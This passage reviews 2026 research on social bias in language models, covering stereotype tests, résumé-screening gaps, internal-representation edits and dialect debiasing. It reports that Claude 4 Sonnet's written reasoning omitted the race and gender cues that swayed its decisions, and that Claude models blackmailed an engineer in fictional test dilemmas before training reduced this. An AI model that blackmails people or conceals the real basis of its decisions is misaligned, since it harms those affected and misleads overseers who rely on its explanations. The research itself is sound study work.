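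In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) of Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested language models, including some released in 2026, on their own set of seven tasks. They conclude that alignment training suppresses stereotypes on obvious tests of bias but leaves them in place on subtler ones. Some of their figures suggest the opposite. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between groups for a position or resource, an obvious test, it refused 22.9% of the time and chose the stereotypical option every time it answered. When it completed sentences, a subtler test, it refused 1.6% of the time and followed the stereotype in 57.4% of its answers.

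Their evidence on refusals is more useful. Across the seven models, the refusal rate was 13.6% for prompts that linked a race with something negative and 3.4% for prompts that linked one with something positive. For Indian castes, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that refuses to call a low-caste person "polluted" but calls a Brahmin "pure" still ranks the castes in the traditional order.

Kumar and colleagues also found the strongest stereotyping for types of bias with few published tests, such as caste. The spot-fix hypothesis predicts this, but the models may have been more biased about caste to begin with.

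### Anti-bias instructions in résumé screening

Amazon could edit its résumé models because it had built them. An employer that rents a language model usually can't change its internals, but it can add an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this under simple conditions. They gave models information technology résumés under different names, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. For four open-weight models, which anyone can download, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points.

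They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, one open-weight model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

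Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's remarks about diversity were responsible, but removing the remarks made little difference. The main tests all included an anti-bias instruction, so they can't show whether the instruction contributed to this bias.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either one, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the problem.

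#### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models themselves. Each layer of a model represents text as vectors. The researchers averaged these over artificial texts about Black people and over similar texts about white people. The difference gave them a race direction, like the gender direction in word vectors, and they found a gender direction in the same way. They then applied

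v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where v is a vector inside the model, u is the race direction scaled to length 1, v · u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about Black people average 3 along the direction and texts about white people average 1, the edit moves every text to 2. It leaves everything unrelated to that direction as it was.

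The edit worked much better than the instructions. In the same realistic conditions, it usually reduced the gaps in the open-weight models to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

This is good evidence that the edit generalises, because the researchers built it from artificial texts that signalled race and gender in other ways, then tested it on real résumés. They also measured decisions, which most tests of concept erasure in word vectors don't do. But the study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so it can't show whether the edit would help older or disabled applicants. After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Only the maker of a commercial model could apply such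 an edit to it, and the study didn't include an edited commercial model.

### Which way the bias runs in 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a much larger paired test of 14 models. It used about 6,000 real job advertisements, with four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. A further test compared men's and women's names. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. The table shows the gaps for eight of the models, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of Black-white pairs in which the two applicants received different answers.

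| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women | Answer differed between Black and white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
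| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Only the oldest model favoured white applicants and men. Its racial gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points economists had measured among large American employers. The newer models favoured Black applicants and women or showed no significant gap. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps in the same direction.

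GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers for the two names in 7.4% of pairs, a larger share than for GPT-3.5-turbo, even though it looks the fairest by average gap, with no significant difference on race or gender. An audit that reported only the average gap would miss these differences because they ran almost equally in both directions, with 871 favouring the white name and 904 the Black name. Some may be random, though the researchers chose the setting that varies the answers least.

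Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first pushed models past neutral and later brought some of them back. If so, the training reached résumé screening but overcorrected, as reweighting may have done in Amsterdam. However, they tested only one model from 2023 and, unlike Sun and colleagues in their work on word associations, didn't compare any model before and after alignment training.

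Other results point in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%.

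Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. The model invited women to interviews slightly more often than men but, in one of Keita and colleagues' comparisons, valued the male version of a résumé $899 higher on average. An employer that tested only the invitations would have missed the disadvantage in pay.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the male and female résumés also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" in one and "people manager" in the other. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Real résumés may differ in similar ways, as Amazon found with verbs such as "executed".

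The researchers also told each model to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with training in fairness. The expert role narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others, so it was no more reliable than the instructions Karvonen and Marks tried.

Keita and colleagues cite several other studies with conflicting results. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Differences in the questions may explain the conflicts as much as differences between the models. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 divide two jobs between two candidates, while Gao and colleagues asked about one candidate at a time. Dialect bias also grew when models compared two people directly. No study has asked the same current models all these questions about the same résumés.

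### Narrow and broad training

Kondapally and colleagues tried to train the dialect bias out of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard version. The training covered only tweets rated separately, so rating them side by side tested whether the fix generalised. On separate ratings, the gap between the dialects shrank for about half of the 12 traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side ratings, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Most of these changes were small, but the training didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings, even for the same kind of tweet and the same dialect.

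Training on broader material may carry over to more situations, judging by an experiment on general misbehaviour rather than group bias. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop its Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional dilemmas. Training an older model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The team then used conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the best result on the original test with about a 28th of the text, and the model also did better in a separate audit. A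 similar experiment on group bias could train one copy of a model on paired tweets and another on broader material about treating people fairly, then test both on résumés.
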